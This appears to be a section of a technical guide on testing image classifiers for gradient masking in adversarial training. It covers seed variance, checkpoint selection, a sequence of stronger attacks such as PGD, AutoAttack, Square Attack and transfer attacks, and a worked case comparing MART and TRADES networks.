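The single run in the first row is too optimistic, because $s$ cannot be estimated from one run. Five seeds per arm seems a sensible minimum. With $s = 0.25$, the difference between two arms then has a seed error of 0.16 points. Combining this with the 0.32 points from the choice of images gives a total error of no more than about 0.35 points, which is the figure to use for claims about new photographs and not just this test set.

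Detecting occasional failures takes more runs than the formula suggests. If one run in six ends in a masked network, as happened in one of the TRADES settings of Li and colleagues, two seeds have a 31% chance of including a failure, five have a 60% chance, and 17 have a 95% chance. A paper should report every run's score, because the average of four good networks and one broken one doesn't represent any of them.

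### Choosing the checkpoint

Early stopping can favour a masked checkpoint, as it may have done for AT-margin. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 50% at epoch 105 and 47% at epoch 120. If the attack used for selection overestimates accuracy by three points at epoch 105 and seven at epoch 120, the measured scores are 53% and 54%. Early stopping then keeps epoch 120, even though it is less robust.

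The risk of false robustness is greatest when the selection attack maximizes the same loss as the training attack, because the network has had all of training to adapt to that loss. Selecting each arm with its own inner loss is therefore a poor rule. Selecting every arm with cross-entropy isn't neutral either, because only the cross-entropy arm is then evaluated against its own training loss.

It is better to evaluate all arms with the same attack, one that combines several losses. For example, the attack could run 20 steps on cross-entropy and 20 on the margin of each of the three highest-scoring wrong classes, with an image counted as robust only if all four runs fail. On 1,000 held-out images, that takes 80,000 gradient evaluations. A training epoch takes about 540,000 passes, so checking after every epoch adds around 15% to the computation. One can then run a stronger attack on the best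 three or four checkpoints, still on held-out images, before using the test set.

Even without masking, the winning checkpoint's held-out score will be a little too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. With about 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the results should include only the test score.

A fair comparison reports the last checkpoint as well as the best. If two arms have equal best checkpoints but one has a much better last checkpoint, its inner loss has reduced overfitting, which is useful but is not the same as raising peak robustness.

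### A sequence of tests for masking

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a long checklist for testing defences, and warn that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. The sequence below adapts their checklist to comparing inner losses, starting with the tests that need the least compute.

| Test | Result that suggests masking |
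|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, margin and KL | A far higher score under the training loss than under another loss |
| Twice the steps, then ten restarts | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Margin attack on each wrong class | A much larger drop than in the AT-CE arm |
| AutoAttack, with each part run separately | One gradient attack fails where another succeeds |
| Square Attack, without gradients | Errors on images that gradient attacks could not fool |
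| Perturbations made on another network | Errors on images that direct attacks could not fool |
| Larger radii | Accuracy stays above chance when the attack can erase the image |

A fair comparison runs PGD on all three losses against every network, using the same number of steps, and reports the scores in a table with one column per loss. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack should count as an error in every column, because a KL attack can push it back to the correct class. A masked AT-margin network should score well in the margin column and noticeably worse in the cross-entropy column.

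All three can still miss the same errors, and PGD scores alone can understate a loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues that stops the training attack early. In three versions, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points under 10-step PGD and by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

**More steps and restarts.** If an attack has converged, doubling its steps should barely change the measured accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ensemble of networks with a claimed accuracy of 48.4% at a radius of 0.01, measured with a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size cut that to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 brought it to 20%, and 250 steps brought it to 10%. With three restarts it was 7%, and an attack that moves along the decision boundary eventually reduced it to zero.

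Adding attack steps without restarts can be misleading. For a network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. The standard error for the subset is 1.6 points, so most of that drop is probably real. Even with many restarts, stable accuracy doesn't prove robustness, as the networks with imbalanced gradients showed.

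**Targeted margin attacks.** Attacking each wrong class in turn nearly always finds more errors than one untargeted attack, so the size of the drop in accuracy matters more than whether there is one. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeting the DLR loss lowered the Mądry network's accuracy by 1.75 points. It lowered the accuracy of a network from MMA training, which tries to enlarge the distance from each image to the decision boundary, by 8.52 points, from 50.26% to 41.74%. If the targeted attack finds few more errors than the untargeted one, Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack is a useful extra check, because a large gap between its results and those of PGD suggests imbalanced gradients.

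**AutoAttack.** The combined score is the right number to publish. For diagnosis, run each of the four attacks on all the images. Croce and Hein did so, and the patterns differ a great deal between networks (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Network | PGD on cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
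| MMA training | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 |
| Network with vanishing gradients | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners activation | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first row shows a healthy network. The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, is clearly weaker. In the third row, cross-entropy fails almost completely because its gradient has vanished, and even Square Attack does far better. This is the network on which dividing the logits by a constant repaired the attack.

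The last row comes from a network whose activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the output jump at tiny changes in the input. Every gradient attack does badly on this network, and FAB finds no errors beyond those on clean images. The combined robust accuracy of 18.50% was still too high for this kind of defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network with the same activation. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum standard and can't certify robustness.

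Carlini and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, and that this should be checked image by image. Averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. For example, if Square Attack fools 40% of the images and PGD fools 50%, the averages look fine even if a quarter of Square Attack's successes are on images that PGD could not fool.

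Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The MMA network passes, because Square Attack is weaker than PGD on cross-entropy, but PGD still overstates the network's robustness by more than eight points.

Adversarial perturbations made on one network often fool another. The networks in a comparison of inner losses are good sources for such transfer attacks because they share an architecture and a training set. For example, perturbations made on the network trained with cross-entropy as the inner loss can be tested on the one trained with the margin loss. If they fool it on images where direct attacks failed, the direct attacks were missing errors.

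A failed transfer attack is little evidence that a network is robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Most CIFAR-10 networks in these comparisons are close to that level.

Accuracy under attack should fall steadily as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attack can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. A higher score means that the attack has failed. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that radius. An unstable chain of logarithms in the code caused the high score, and a better attack brought accuracy below 5% at a radius of only 0.031.

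The score to compare between arms is the share of images that survive every attack. If, out of 100 images, one attack fools numbers 1 to 50 and another fools numbers 41 to 90, each attack leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the network is robust on at most ten images. An arm that shows signs of masking doesn't necessarily rank last. If its network drops ten points and still has the highest share of surviving images, it is the best candidate so far, though its score is less trustworthy and should be tested with more attacks.

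### A worked case: the MART network

Gowal and colleagues trained a large MART network, a WideResNet-70-16, with the extra images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% in their stronger test. The difference is about 1,045 images on the full test set, or about 20 times the standard error of a single score.

The ranking of MART and TRADES depends on the test. Their best TRADES network, which has the same architecture and also uses extra images, scored 67.16% under 40-step PGD and 65.87% in the stronger test. MART leads it by 3.9 points under PGD but trails it by 5.2 in the stronger test. The comparison isn't controlled, because the TRADES network also used weight averaging and a different activation function and was tested with twice as many PGD steps. Still, the extra steps would need to have a very large effect to explain the reversal.

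The drop of 10.45 points is suspicious partly because the TRADES network lost only 1.3. Without such a baseline, it is hard to know what size of drop is normal. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with standard adversarial training and early stopping, and its accuracy fell from 57.82% under 40-step PGD to 50.08% in the stronger test. A drop of almost eight points would look like clear masking in an AT-margin network on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it also occurs with standard adversarial training. Every new dataset therefore needs its own AT-CE baseline, tested with the same attacks.

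The two published MART scores are not enough to tell what the 20-step attack was missing, because the stronger test adds steps, restarts, new losses and targeted attacks all at once. Rerunning PGD with 200 steps instead of 20, then with ten restarts, and then with a targeted margin loss would separate those causes. If most of the drop appeared only with the targeted loss, the problem would be the original attack's search direction, and running that attack for more steps would not have exposed it.
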